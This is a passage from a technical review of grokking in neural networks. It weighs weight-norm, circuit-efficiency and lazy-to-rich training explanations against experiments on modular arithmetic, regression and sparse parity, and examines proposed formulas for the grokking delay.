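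The circuit efficiency theory rules out less, because it compares circuits at equal logits. Under cross-entropy loss, a network without weight decay can keep increasing its logits, and its norm grows with them. Suppose a two-layer network's logits grow with the square of its norm, and the correct answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one by 9 when the norm is 30 and by 32 when the norm has reached 40. Shrinking the later network until its lead was 9 again would reduce its norm to about 21, compared with 30 for the earlier network, so the network became more efficient even though its norm rose.

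### Lazy and rich training

A network trains lazily when its weights move so little that a straight-line approximation describes its output:

new output ≈ starting output + the sum, over all weights, of (starting slope × change in the weight).

The slope of a weight is how fast the output for a given input changes as that weight changes. These slopes act as the network's features. While the slopes keep their starting values, training only changes how the network combines the features set by its random starting weights. In rich training the slopes change too, so the network learns new features.

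A toy network with a single weight shows what makes training lazy. Suppose the weight w starts at w₀, the output is S × (w² − w₀²) for a fixed multiplier S, and the network has to learn to output 1. With w₀ = 1 and S = 1, the weight must rise from 1 to 1.41, and the slope, 2Sw, rises by 41%. With w₀ = 1 and S = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the slope rises by 0.5%. With w₀ = 10 and S = 1, the weight must rise from 10 to 10.05, and the slope again rises by 0.5%. Large starting weights and a large output multiplier both put a solution so close to the start that the slopes barely change during training. Theorists had worked this out for real networks by 2019, and had shown that very wide networks are also nearly lazy under common settings.

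The amount of data a lazy network needs to generalise depends on its neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step that raises the output for one input also raises it for another. A lazy network generalises from few examples if the kernel suits the task. Otherwise, it can often still fit its training data but does badly on new inputs.

### Late generalisation with no weight decay

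Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a grokking network first fits its training data lazily, with features that suit the task badly, and generalises later, when it learns better ones. Their main example is a regression task, in which the network predicts a number. Each input x is a list of D random numbers. The correct output is ½(β·x)², half the square of a weighted sum of those numbers with fixed weights β. The network averages the outputs of many units, each of which computes its own weighted sum h and returns h + (ε/2)h². The setting ε determines how much weight the untrained network gives to the squared term.

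The starting kernel favours linear functions, but the target consists entirely of squares and products. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With D = 100, and ignoring constant factors, only a network that learns features can generalise when trained on between about 100 and 10,000 examples.

Kumar and colleagues trained this network by plain gradient descent with no weight decay. The training loss fell early while the test loss rose, because the network was fitting the target with linear functions. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, its units began to line up with β, and the test loss fell. The weight norm rose during training. With 50 examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the two losses fell together.

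They argue that delayed generalisation arises when a network starts lazy, its starting features suit the task badly, and the training set is large enough for rich training to succeed but too small for training and test loss to move together. They could also produce it by choosing the labels. They ranked possible sets of labels by how well each matched the starting kernel. The network generalised at once on the best-matched set, grokked on the 70th, and never generalised on the 100th.

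The paper presents the intermediate range as a prediction from earlier theory about kernels, which would make the result use-novel. But the theory predicted only that grokking could occur somewhere in a wide range, so if it hadn't appeared at one setting, researchers would have tried others. The rising norm is more informative because it contradicts the strong weight-norm account. Thilak and colleagues attributed slingshots to adaptive steps, which plain gradient descent lacks, so slingshots can't be necessary for grokking either.

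A second counterexample uses addition modulo 23, again with plain gradient descent, no weight decay and a rising weight norm. The grokking is mild. In one run of this kind, training accuracy became perfect after about 2,000 passes and the network generalised after 3,000 to 4,000, a much shorter delay than the roughly thousandfold one in the famous division run. Kumar and colleagues also used a lenient split, training on 90% of the table, so about 86% of the unseen sums had their mirror image (b + a for a + b) in the training set.

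Both examples use squared error, which holds the outputs near fixed targets, so the norm can't have risen only because the logits did. Kumar and colleagues say that their generalising solutions have a higher norm than the memorising ones before them, which contradicts the core of the circuit efficiency theory. However, the earlier solutions had not fitted the data exactly. A memorising solution that fitted the data as exactly as the final one might have needed an even larger norm, but they do not report such a solution.

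Others have since reported grokking with rising norms. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), which argues that the norm is the cause, cites work by Golechha that found this in models trained without weight decay on handwritten digits and film reviews.

### Do large weights matter only because they make training lazy?

Kumar and colleagues agree with *Omnigrok* that large starting weights delay generalisation, but argue that this is because they make the network nearly linear in its weights, not because good solutions have small norms. Other ways of making a network lazy should then have the same effect. In their two-layer network, the delay and the final test loss depended on the output multiplier times the square of the starting scale, the same combination as in the one-weight example. They also removed grokking from the digits task with oversized weights by lowering the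 multiplier, without changing the starting norm. On the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, a multiplier of 0.15 nearly removed the delay.

These experiments separate the two theories less cleanly than they seem to. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying the output by 100 has the same effect as multiplying every weight by 10, so the network can represent any given function with a tenth of the norm. A supporter of the weight-norm account can therefore argue that the multiplier lowered w_c, the norm at which solutions generalise, without changing the starting norm. Both theories then predict a longer delay, and only the runs with a rising norm can distinguish them.

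Another test combined the multiplier with weight decay. With a multiplier of 0.5, the transformer grokked after a long delay at λ = 1 and showed no delay at λ = 5. Kumar and colleagues reasoned that strong weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training, so a lazier start should bring the delay back. The delay did return when they raised the multiplier to 1.4 at λ = 5. The same prediction could also follow from the weight-norm account, by the same argument about w_c.

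The lazy-to-rich theory also has a problem with that transformer. If the network's early training had been lazy, the linear approximation should have tracked its loss while it memorised, but the two diverged quickly and the network still grokked. Kumar and colleagues accept that the change from lazy to rich training is sufficient for late generalisation but not necessary. Their theory therefore explains their own regression network better than it explains the standard example of grokking.

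### A proof that the change is sudden

In November 2023 Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, gave the idea a proof. They consider networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The weights start α times larger than some fixed setting, the starting outputs are zero, and weight decay is small. In classification the network soon fits its data lazily, with hardly any change in the direction of its weights. Weight decay then shrinks all the weights together, so that after time t they are about

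α × e^(−λt)

times the fixed setting. While this factor is large, tiny changes of direction are enough to fit the data. When it has fallen to about 1, they no longer are, and the network has to learn features. That happens at

t ≈ (1/λ) × ln α.

With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the change comes after about 4,600 units of time, where one unit is one step at a learning rate of 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is 460,000 steps. Doubling α adds only about 690 units, while halving λ doubles the total time.

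The theorem also shows that the change is sudden. For any percentage, however small, if α is large enough, the network is still at the lazy solution that percentage before the critical time and has reached a rich one by the same percentage after it. The lazy solution is the one the starting kernel would give. The rich one satisfies a necessary condition for having the largest margin for its norm. The margin is the correct answer's smallest lead across the training examples.

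Here the norm does fall, as in *Omnigrok*, and the delay depends on λ in the same way. The proof also explains why solutions at large and small norms should differ, which the measured curves of training and test loss did not.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. Raising α from 1 to 100 delayed the jump in test accuracy. They had set the last layer to zero, so the untrained network's outputs were zero at every α. Oversized starting outputs therefore can't have caused the delay on this task, though they might have for handwritten digits.

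Without any weight decay, the same network still generalised, but its test accuracy rose from near 0% to 100% only between 10^100 and 10^10,000 units of time. Lyu and colleagues could simulate this only by enlarging the steps as the loss shrank. No ordinary run lasts that long, yet Power and colleagues' division run had generalised without weight decay in under a million steps. Something that Lyu and colleagues had excluded from their experiment, perhaps the Adam optimiser or the noise from small batches, must have made that run generalise sooner.

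### Misgrokking

If late training replaces one kind of solution with another, the new solution could be worse. Lyu and colleagues built such a case and named it "misgrokking". Their network multiplies each input x_k by u_k² − v_k², where u_k and v_k are trainable weights, and adds the results. The sign of the total determines the class.

Because the multipliers are differences of squares, a small norm for the weights means a small sum of the multipliers' absolute values. Late training therefore favours solutions that use few inputs. Lazy training keeps the sum of the multipliers' squares small, which favours solutions that use many inputs with small multipliers.

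A network should grok when the true rule depends on few inputs. Lyu and colleagues trained one on 256 examples, each with 100,000 inputs, only three of which affected the label. By standard bounds, ignoring constant factors, the lazy solution needs about 300,000 examples to generalise and the late one about 100. The network fitted its training data, failed on new examples for a long time and then reached 100% test accuracy.

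For misgrokking, they reversed the match by drawing two clouds of points separated by a wide gap along a random direction, so that nearly every input carried a little information about the class. Trained on 32 examples, the network soon reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. After much longer training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes.

This differs from ungrokking because nobody removed any data, and from the anti-grokking that Prakash and Martin found on digits without weight decay because here weight decay drives the change. As with ungrokking, the falling norm is hard to reconcile with the weight-norm account. The circuit efficiency theory, published two months earlier, could have yielded the same prediction. Its three ingredients describe a generalising circuit that is efficient and slow to learn. If that circuit is inefficient and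 quick to learn, test accuracy should start high and then fall.

### Is a case built to satisfy a theorem a prediction?

Misgrokking, like Poisson's bright spot, was temporally novel as far as its discoverers knew, and they derived it from the theory before producing it. Unlike the wave theory of light, though, a correct theorem about these networks can't turn out to be wrong about them. The experiment could have failed only if α was too small or λ too large for the theorem's limit to be a good approximation, or if the network reached a solution that meets the necessary condition without having the largest margin. The sensible response to a failure would have been to increase α rather than doubt the proof.

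Someone who holds a rival view, that competing circuits explain modular addition, can also accept the proof and predict the same collapse. The result is about equally likely under both views, so it does little to favour either. It is better described as a demonstration that the effect can exist.

It is uncertain whether ordinary grokking has the same cause as grokking in the theorem. One test would be to find an ordinary task on which lazy training generalises well and small-norm solutions do badly, predict the collapse, and then train a standard network on it. Lyu and colleagues did not try this. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports a late collapse in transformers that depends on weight decay, which may be a good place to start.

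### Students that learn from a grokked network

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) give more evidence against falling norms in *When Data Falls Short*. They used distillation, in which a student network learns to match a trained teacher's output probabilities, usually while also training on the correct answers. The teacher was a small transformer that had grokked addition and subtraction modulo 113 on 35% of the data. The students had to learn the same operations modulo 107.

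Without a teacher, networks did not grok on 25% of the data or less. With 20%, they still failed after 30,000 training steps, with or without weight decay. Students with a teacher generalised on both 25% and 20%, even without weight decay. In those runs the weight norm rose continuously. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential, and that distillation makes grokking possible below the critical data size.

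The claim about data size depends on what "critical" means. For modulo 107, 20% of the table is about 2,290 sums. Varma and colleagues estimated D_crit at 500 to 1,000 sums for the similar task modulo 113, and one of their networks generalised from 1,532 sums after some 18 million steps. The smallest training sets in *When Data Falls Short* contain 10% of the table, or about 1,145 sums, which is still above Varma and colleagues' estimate. They come from an experiment that moved a grokked network from one modulus to the other. Training probably stopped before the untaught networks could generalise. On this reading, the teacher usefully speeds up generalisation, but the result doesn't contradict the circuit efficiency theory.

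The rising norm doesn't contradict it either. The students trained on a variant of cross-entropy, which rewards ever larger logits, and Singh and colleagues did not compare norms at equal logits. The teacher also supplies information that the training sums lack. With 30% of the data and no teacher, networks with weight decay grokked within 15,000 steps, but those without it did not. So the study shows that a network can generalise without weight decay when a teacher helps it, but gives little evidence about how a network would do so without a teacher.

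A harder test would use fewer than 500 sums. If a student learned the rule from its teacher and then kept training without the teacher, with weight decay, the efficiency theory implies that it should lose the rule, as in ungrokking.

### Does grokking in regression need weight decay?

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a more general result than Lyu and colleagues, without assuming large starting weights. When weight decay λ is very weak, a network first follows the path it would have taken without weight decay, until the training gradient vanishes. Then, over a time of order 1/λ, it drifts towards solutions with a lower norm while fitting the training data equally well. They did not prove that test loss improves during the drift.

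In reviewing earlier work, they write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking "cannot occur in regression tasks unless weight decay is used". But a few sentences earlier they cite Kumar and colleagues for grokking without weight decay, and the main example in that work is a regression task.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as having fitted the data. For Boursier and colleagues, the training loss reaches zero and stays there while the test loss falls. When every squared error is zero, the gradient is also zero, so plain gradient descent stops and only another force, such as weight decay, can move the weights. In the polynomial example of Kumar and colleagues, the training loss is low but not zero when the test loss falls, and the remaining error drives feature learning. The results are compatible, but the sentence is too strong if grokking only requires the training loss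 to fall much earlier than the test loss.

The addition task modulo 23 shows why the looser definition matters. A network can choose the right answer for every training sum while its outputs are still some way from their targets of 0 and 1, so its training accuracy is perfect but its squared error can still fall. Grokking in the original sense occurred on this task with squared error and no weight decay.

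Random noise, like weight decay, can move a network towards a solution that generalises after it has fitted the training data exactly. An appendix by Lyu and colleagues describes a regression problem in which noise is added to the targets at each step. The network first reaches a solution with zero training loss that generalises badly. Much later, the noise has moved it to one that still has zero training loss but almost no test error. The statement by Boursier and colleagues therefore holds for plain gradient descent after an exact fit, but not for training methods in general.

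Weight decay can also leave the error that rich training needs. For example, if a single weight w should equal 1 and the total loss is ½(w − 1)² + (λ/2)w², the minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.01, the weight settles at about 0.99. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives this leftover error for networks trained with squared error, and finds that it is proportionally larger in the parts of the target that suit the starting kernel worst, where the network most needs new features. The lazy-to-rich theory and the theories based on weight decay may therefore describe the same process in some networks.

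### The reply that other pressures act like weight decay

To explain grokking without weight decay, Varma and colleagues suggest that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of weight decay and any other pressures that favour efficient circuits. If so, grokking should slow down as weight decay (λ) falls but need not disappear at λ = 0.

Theory gives this some support. In classification, gradient descent without weight decay tends towards solutions with a large margin relative to their norm, which is close to what the efficiency theory means by an efficient circuit. But the experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that this pressure alone can be far too weak to matter in any real run. The reply therefore depends on a stronger pressure, which may have to differ between experiments.

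Penalties other than weight decay can produce grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced weight decay with either a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values or one that favours low-rank weight matrices. Networks grokked modular addition with each penalty, and the delay before they generalised was longer when the penalty was weaker. With the penalty on absolute values, the ordinary weight norm rose while the network generalised. A broader efficiency theory could accommodate this by measuring a circuit's efficiency in terms of whatever quantity the training penalises.

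The broader theory is harder to test, because anyone who sees a network generalise without weight decay can always attribute it to a hidden pressure. The theory gains support only if that pressure can be measured independently of the grokking it explains. One check is possible if the hidden pressure adds to weight decay. If the delay is inversely proportional to λ plus a fixed hidden amount, say 0.01, then cutting λ from 1 to 0.1 should lengthen the delay about ninefold, while cutting it from 0.01 to 0 should only double it. An experimenter could estimate the hidden amount from runs with weight decay and then predict the delay in runs without it.

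It is also unclear whether a falling norm causes generalisation even when the two occur together. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 runs had a real delay between memorisation and generalisation, and in all 14 the norm had fallen by the time the network generalised. Runs whose norm fell faster also generalised sooner. However, the norm at memorisation was almost unrelated to when they generalised (rank correlation of 0.06), although the weight-norm account implies that a network whose norm has further to fall should take longer.

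*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that the two theories put cause and effect in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues hold that the falling norm brings the network to a region where it can generalise, while Varma and colleagues hold that the network first develops an efficient circuit, and weight decay can then reduce the norm without harming accuracy. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tried to separate the norm from changes in the network's internal representation with a norm-matched control. Over 30 runs, the change in representation was the better signal that generalisation was about to begin.

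In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 with α = 8 and no weight decay, while holding the weight norm constant. The network still generalised, so it did not need a falling norm. But fixing the norm also stops a network from lowering its loss simply by enlarging all its weights, so the constraint may have had some of the effect that weight decay usually has.

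## Numerical predictions: how much data and how long a delay

Two theories from 2022 give numbers that an experiment can check. The theory of slow representation learning gives the share of the data that a network needs, at least on a small artificial task, and the weight-norm account gives a formula for the grokking delay. Such numbers are rare in this field, and Varma and colleagues largely gave up on them after their power law for logits failed. These numbers are also easy to overrate, because a formula can closely fit the same runs that supplied its inputs.

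### Equations between numbers

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues used a simple network that learns ordinary addition, without taking remainders. The network represents each number i by an embedding E_i, a list of adjustable values. To answer a + b, it adds E_a and E_b and passes only the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer.

The theory is about training sums that share an answer. If 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 are both in the training set, the decoder must give 4 for both. Assume that it gives the same answer only when it receives the same input. Then

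E_0 + E_4 = E_1 + E_3.

Every such pair adds an equation, and enough equations force the embeddings onto a line with equal steps, like the marks on a ruler.

Suppose a network is learning to add the numbers 0 to 3, and its training set is 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3, 1 + 2 and 2 + 2. The first two sums give E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, so the step from E_1 to E_2 equals the step from E_0 to E_1. The next two give E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2, so the step from E_2 to E_3 is the same again. These equal steps make E_1 + E_3 equal to E_2 + E_2. The decoder gives 4 for 2 + 2, so it also gives 4 for 1 + 3, even though 1 + 3 was not a training example. Without 0 + 3 in the training set, the training sums would not constrain E_3, and the network would have no basis for answering 1 + 3.

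### Why the threshold is near 40%

The equations don't determine the position of the first number or the spacing between numbers, but neither matters. There are p positions to find for p numbers, so p − 2 independent equations are enough, or eight for the numbers 0 to 9.

Liu and colleagues count a + b and b + a as one sum, which leaves 55 sums with 19 possible answers. A group of n training sums with the same answer gives n − 1 equations, so a training set gives as many equations as it has sums, minus the number of different answers. A random set of 22 sums, 40% of the total, has between 13 and 14 different answers on average, which leaves about eight equations. The average is about five equations with 17 sums and between 12 and 13 with 28.

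This count is only a guide, because some equations follow from others. Liu and colleagues did the full calculation for training sets of different sizes, checking whether the equations leave only the start and the step length free. The probability of this rises steeply at around 40% of the data.

They then trained networks and measured the share of all possible equations that the learned embeddings satisfied. The number of steps needed for this share to pass 95% changed abruptly at about the same 40%.

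The predicted threshold of 40% follows from p and the list of sums, so anyone could have calculated it before training, without fitting it to the networks. The paper doesn't say whether the calculation or the runs came first. Power and colleagues' curves had already suggested that a threshold exists, so only its value was new. As a rough judgement, the probability of finding a threshold this close to 40% is 0.8 if the theory is true of this simple network and 0.2 if it is false. The result therefore raises a 20% belief in the theory to 50%.

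The paper adds that its threshold agrees with what Power and colleagues had found. This can only mean that a threshold exists in both cases, because the 40% figure is specific to p = 10. The number of equations needed grows in proportion to p, while the number of available sums grows with p². For p = 97, the same rough count suggests that about 290 sums would supply enough equations, which is only 6% of the 4,753 available.

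### What the threshold leaves out

The weak point is the assumption that the decoder gives the same answer only for the same input. A real decoder can also learn to give 4 for two unrelated inputs, which amounts to memorising. This happened in the team's own experiments. The team trained networks on 45 of the 55 sums, about twice the threshold, and with some settings the networks fitted those sums but did not reach 90% accuracy on the rest within 100,000 steps. So 40% is the least data from which a network could learn the arrangement, and whether it does depends on how it is trained.

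A perfect arrangement also doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy. Only 9 + 9 gives 18, so a network that never trained on that sum has no way to learn which output stands for 18. The same goes for the answers 0, 1 and 17. (Modular addition avoids this problem, because every answer belongs to many sums.)

A more serious problem is that the equations fail for modular addition, the standard test task. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 all make 6. Suppose the embeddings are arrows of length 1 from the centre of the clock to each hour. Each pair then adds up to an arrow pointing at 3, but the three sums have lengths of 1, 1.7 and 2. The decoder therefore receives three different inputs and must give the same answer for all of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest counting inputs as equal when the decoder treats them alike. That seems reasonable, but calculating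 the threshold would then require knowing the decoder as well as the list of sums.

The theory also predicts how long the arrangement takes to form. Liu and colleagues assume that the embeddings move as if training directly reduced the average squared error in the equations. Different parts of this error then shrink exponentially at different rates, and the slowest part determines when the arrangement is finished. If the slowest rate is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.001, that part of the error shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 10,000 steps. The slowest rate is usually zero below the threshold, because some embedding can take any position. Above the threshold, the rate rises with the amount of data, so the arrangement finishes sooner.

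Trained networks showed the same trend but took different numbers of steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the numbers differ because their simplified description leaves out the decoder. The first paper on grokking had already reported the trend, so this part of the theory fits a result that was already known. This part also concerns the time needed to form a good arrangement, which is not quite the grokking delay, because the delay starts only when the network has fitted its training data.

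### A formula for the delay

The weight-norm account addresses the delay itself. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues derive a formula by treating weight decay as the only thing that still changes the weights once the network has fitted its data. A norm that starts at w₀ then shrinks exponentially:

w(t) ≈ w₀ × e^(−λt).

Setting this equal to w_c, the norm at which solutions generalise, gives

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) ÷ λ.

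Dividing t by the learning rate converts it into steps. If a network starts at twice w_c and the learning rate is 0.001, the delay is 693 steps with λ = 1. Halving λ to 0.5 doubles the delay to 1,386 steps. Lyu and colleagues later proved a result of the same form for the change from lazy to rich training.

Liu and colleagues checked the formula on the small network that learns to imitate another, with α = 2. They varied λ between 0.03 and 1 and recorded when 95% of the network's predictions came within 0.01 of their targets. The time to reach this threshold didn't depend on λ for the training data but was inversely proportional to λ for the test data, as the formula predicts.

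The proportionality contains no fitted number, but it is easier to satisfy than the formula's other prediction, the number of steps. In this task the test loss was lowest near α = 1, so w₀/w_c was about 2, and the learning rate was 0.0003. If weight decay acted directly on the weights, the delay should have been about 2,300 steps at λ = 1 and 77,000 at λ = 0.03. Liu and colleagues report the proportionality but no comparison with predicted step counts like these.

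The result went beyond the first paper's measurements, but it does little to distinguish between the theories. Any theory in which weight decay slowly moves a network from one solution to another gives a time of order 1/λ, whether generalisation is caused by the norm, an efficient circuit or the learning of new features.

### The norm-separation law

On arithmetic, the norm rises while a network memorises, so the starting norm is the wrong place to begin. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the moment when the network has fitted its data. Their law, published in March 2026, is

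delay ≈ (1/r) × ln(V_fit/V_gen),

where V_fit is the squared weight norm at that moment, V_gen is the squared norm after the network has generalised, and r is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. They derive it up to a constant factor, under simplifying assumptions such as a network that is nearly linear in its weights. They then compared it with 293 training runs, most of them with a one-layer transformer that trained on half of an addition table.

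In ten runs on addition modulo 97, the squared norm followed an exponential curve almost perfectly, shrinking towards a floor by about 0.14% per step. Truong and colleagues compare this with a nominal rate of 0.1%, the learning rate times λ, and attribute the difference to the AdamW optimiser. This seems mistaken, because taking 0.1% off every weight takes 0.2% off the squared norm. The norm therefore shrank more slowly than it would have under weight decay alone, presumably because the training gradient opposed the decay.

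The paper's calculated delays for different moduli correspond to a rate of 0.2%, although the paper describes the rate as fitted. The 2022 formula therefore gives the same delays if it is given a later starting point, and its only inputs from the runs are the two norms. The table compares these delays with the measured ones and includes the formula's results for the paper's runs on multiplication.

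| Task | Squared norm at fitting | Squared norm after generalising | Delay from the formula (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, p = 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| Addition, p = 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,322 | 950 |
| Addition, p = 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,004 | 585 |
| Multiplication, p = 53 | 10,431 | 257 | 1,850 | 4,280 |
| Multiplication, p = 97 | 9,622 | 394 | 1,600 | 3,320 |

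The formula gives the right order of magnitude for the delay, and the calculated and measured delays have a correlation of 0.91 across the seven moduli for addition. But from p = 53 to p = 127 the measured delay fell 3.6-fold, while the calculated delay fell only 1.7-fold.

The law has more trouble explaining multiplication. Truong and colleagues say that larger norms at fitting lengthened the delay there, as the law predicts. But the predicted delay grows only logarithmically with the norm. At p = 97 the formula makes the delay for multiplication about 1.2 times that for addition, while the measured delay was 3.5 times as long. The difference between the two tasks is also puzzling because, leaving out zero, multiplication modulo a prime p is addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabelled, and the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols.

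The dependence on λ is closer to the law. When λ fell from 1 to 0.1, the delay grew roughly twelvefold, while the formula with the measured norms included predicts about 8.5-fold. The dependence on the learning rate fits badly. Cutting the learning rate twentyfold should have made generalisation take about twenty times as long, but the average time rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, nearly 120 times as long. Truong and colleagues report a good straight-line fit between the time and the inverse of the learning rate (R² = 0.92), but the line misses the origin by a wide margin, so the two are not proportional.

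The law also applies only after a network has memorised its training data. In all five runs with λ = 1 and plain stochastic gradient descent, the optimiser the law was derived for, weight decay shrank the weights to almost nothing before the network had memorised the data.

### A delay calculated in hindsight

An experimenter chooses λ, the learning rate and the modulus before a run, but both norms in the law come from the run itself. V_gen is available only after the network has generalised, and by then the delay is over. The law can therefore explain a delay but not forecast it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they cannot predict the norms in advance.

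A later version of the paper proposes estimating V_gen before the network generalises, which would allow a real forecast. The experimenter would measure the norm when the network has fitted its data, fit an exponential curve to the next 50 to 100 steps, and use the curve's floor as the estimate. Over 60 runs with the same settings, the calculated delay was off by 35% on average and too long in 57.

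The delay varied between those runs with a standard deviation of about 19% of its mean, so using the average delay of earlier runs as the prediction, without any theory, would have given an error of about 15%. The procedure could still be useful for a new task or a new value of λ, where no earlier average exists, and it needs to be tested in those cases.

The sparse-parity experiment used the same task as Pearce and colleagues, the parity of three binary digits, in inputs of 20, 30 or 40 digits. None of the 15 runs grokked. All of them learned the task, but test accuracy rose with training accuracy or slightly before it. The squared norm ended 1.6 to 2 times higher than when the network fitted its data. Truong and colleagues count this as a correct prediction, because under the law grokking requires the norm to be much higher at fitting than after generalisation.

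It is better described as an explanation after the event. The researchers learned that the norms were in the wrong order by measuring them in the same 15 runs, and the theory does not predict that order before a network is trained. Elsewhere the paper even lists parity learning among the tasks that have the ingredients for a delay. Pearce and colleagues had also produced grokking on this task, so the outcome depends on the training settings as well as the task. A forecast would have had to specify which settings remove the delay.

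### Holding the norm in place

In June 2026, some of the same researchers published *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, which reports a more direct test. They first let a small network learn addition modulo 59 without fixing its weight norm, and recorded the norm when the network generalised. This norm, w_c, was about 54.6 and varied by only 1 to 2% when the share of the addition table used for training ranged from 30% to 65%. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights. At some point after it had fitted its training data, they began rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple, ρ, of w_c.

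The networks generalised at every norm tested, but they took much longer at higher ones. The median time was 1,492 steps at ρ = 0.85, 4,077 at ρ = 1, 13,426 at ρ = 1.15 and 27,925 at ρ = 1.3. Up to ρ = 1.25 the times follow an exponential curve,

time ∝ e^(7.6ρ),

so raising the norm by a tenth of w_c roughly doubles the time. At ρ = 1.3 the time was about 30% shorter than this curve would give.

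An exponential law and a logarithmic law can both hold for the same network, because they describe different times. The logarithmic law gives the time a freely shrinking norm takes to get from one value to another, while the exponential law gives the time a network needs to learn the rule when its norm is fixed. At ρ = 1.3, learning takes about seven times as long as at ρ = 1, so a network whose norm is shrinking makes little progress until the norm is close to w_c. The network then appears to generalise at a critical norm, although generalisation doesn't require any particular norm.

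The experiment is harder to reconcile with the logarithmic law as an explanation. In the 2022 formula, the whole delay is the time the norm takes to reach w_c, so setting the norm to w_c directly should remove most or all of the delay. But networks held at ρ = 1 took about as long as those that trained freely, and rescaling the weights once, then letting them train freely, changed the time by no more than about 15%. The network apparently needs most of those steps to reorganise its weights, whatever their overall size. The formula may work for freely trained networks because the norm happens to fall over the same period, or because weight decay also controls how fast the weights reorganise.

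The results also bear on two doubts about the U-shaped test-loss curve measured in *Omnigrok*. One was that networks held at large norms did badly because their training stopped too early. This seems at least partly right for arithmetic. The team had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. At the lowest learning rate, no network held at ρ = 1.3 generalised within 20,000 steps, but most had done so by step 30,000.

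The other doubt was that a larger norm slows training only because Adam's steps are small relative to large weights. If so, a network with a 30% larger norm would need a learning rate only 30% higher to compensate. Even with eight times the learning rate, networks held at ρ = 1.3 needed 16,893 steps, four times as many as those at ρ = 1 with the original rate, so the norm also matters for some other reason.

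In this study, the team controlled the supposed cause. They measured w_c in a separate free run and chose ρ before each run with a held norm. But they got the exponent by fitting the results. No theory had predicted 7.6, or even an exponential curve, and the team doesn't claim otherwise. The weight-norm account had implied only that a high norm should hinder generalisation.

The fitted exponent was similar at other moduli, with separate fits for p = 41, 53, 59 and 71 giving values between 7.1 and 7.9. Anyone who had measured it at one modulus could therefore have forecast how the time to generalise grows with ρ at the others. The team left out p = 31 because networks held at ρ = 0.85 did not generalise within the time allowed. The same forecast would have failed for a small attention network, whose time to generalise rose about a hundredfold between ρ = 0.85 and 1.15, compared with ninefold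 in the first network.

Many practical networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that the size of most weights hardly affects the output. With layer normalisation, holding the norm of one part of the attention network high delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two.

Sparse parity produced grokking in this study, which is further evidence that its absence in the March runs was due to their settings. The norm at generalisation again depended on λ and hardly on the learning rate but, unlike in modular addition, it also changed with the amount of training data.

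### Norms across architectures

If w_c were about the same for different kinds of network, an experimenter could know it before training a new one. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared several kinds on addition modulo 97, training on 20% of the table. With settings tuned separately for each, the average delay was 50,800 steps for a transformer and 45,600 for a plain four-layer network. An earlier comparison had found the transformer's delay to be about twice as long, mainly because its settings were poorly chosen.

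According to the summary in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Manir and Rupa also recorded the typical size of a weight (its root mean square) at the moment of generalisation. It averaged 0.0219 over five networks, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. That is fairly consistent for such different networks, but they trained each one only once. The 15% spread may also matter more than it seems to, because in the experiments that held the norm fixed, a norm 15% higher made generalisation take about three times as long.

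Two of the five networks differed in their activation function, the rule by which units respond to their input. One used ReLU and the other GELU, a smoother version. They generalised at the same typical weight size, but one delay was 6.9 times as long as the other. If both trained with the same λ and learning rate, the logarithmic formula can hardly explain this. A delay 6.9 times as long requires the ratio of the two norms to be raised to the power 6.9, so if the faster network's norm halved, the slower network's would have had to fall about 120-fold.

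Differences between random starts cause the same difficulty. Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer network five times with identical settings. Four runs grokked, after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised after 400,000 steps. If the norm fell by a third in the fastest run, under the formula it would have to fall about 70-fold in the slowest run that grokked.

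No theory predicted the figure of 0.0219, which was measured at the moment of generalisation. It could now be used to predict the norm at which a sixth kind of network generalises, but not how long that network takes to generalise.
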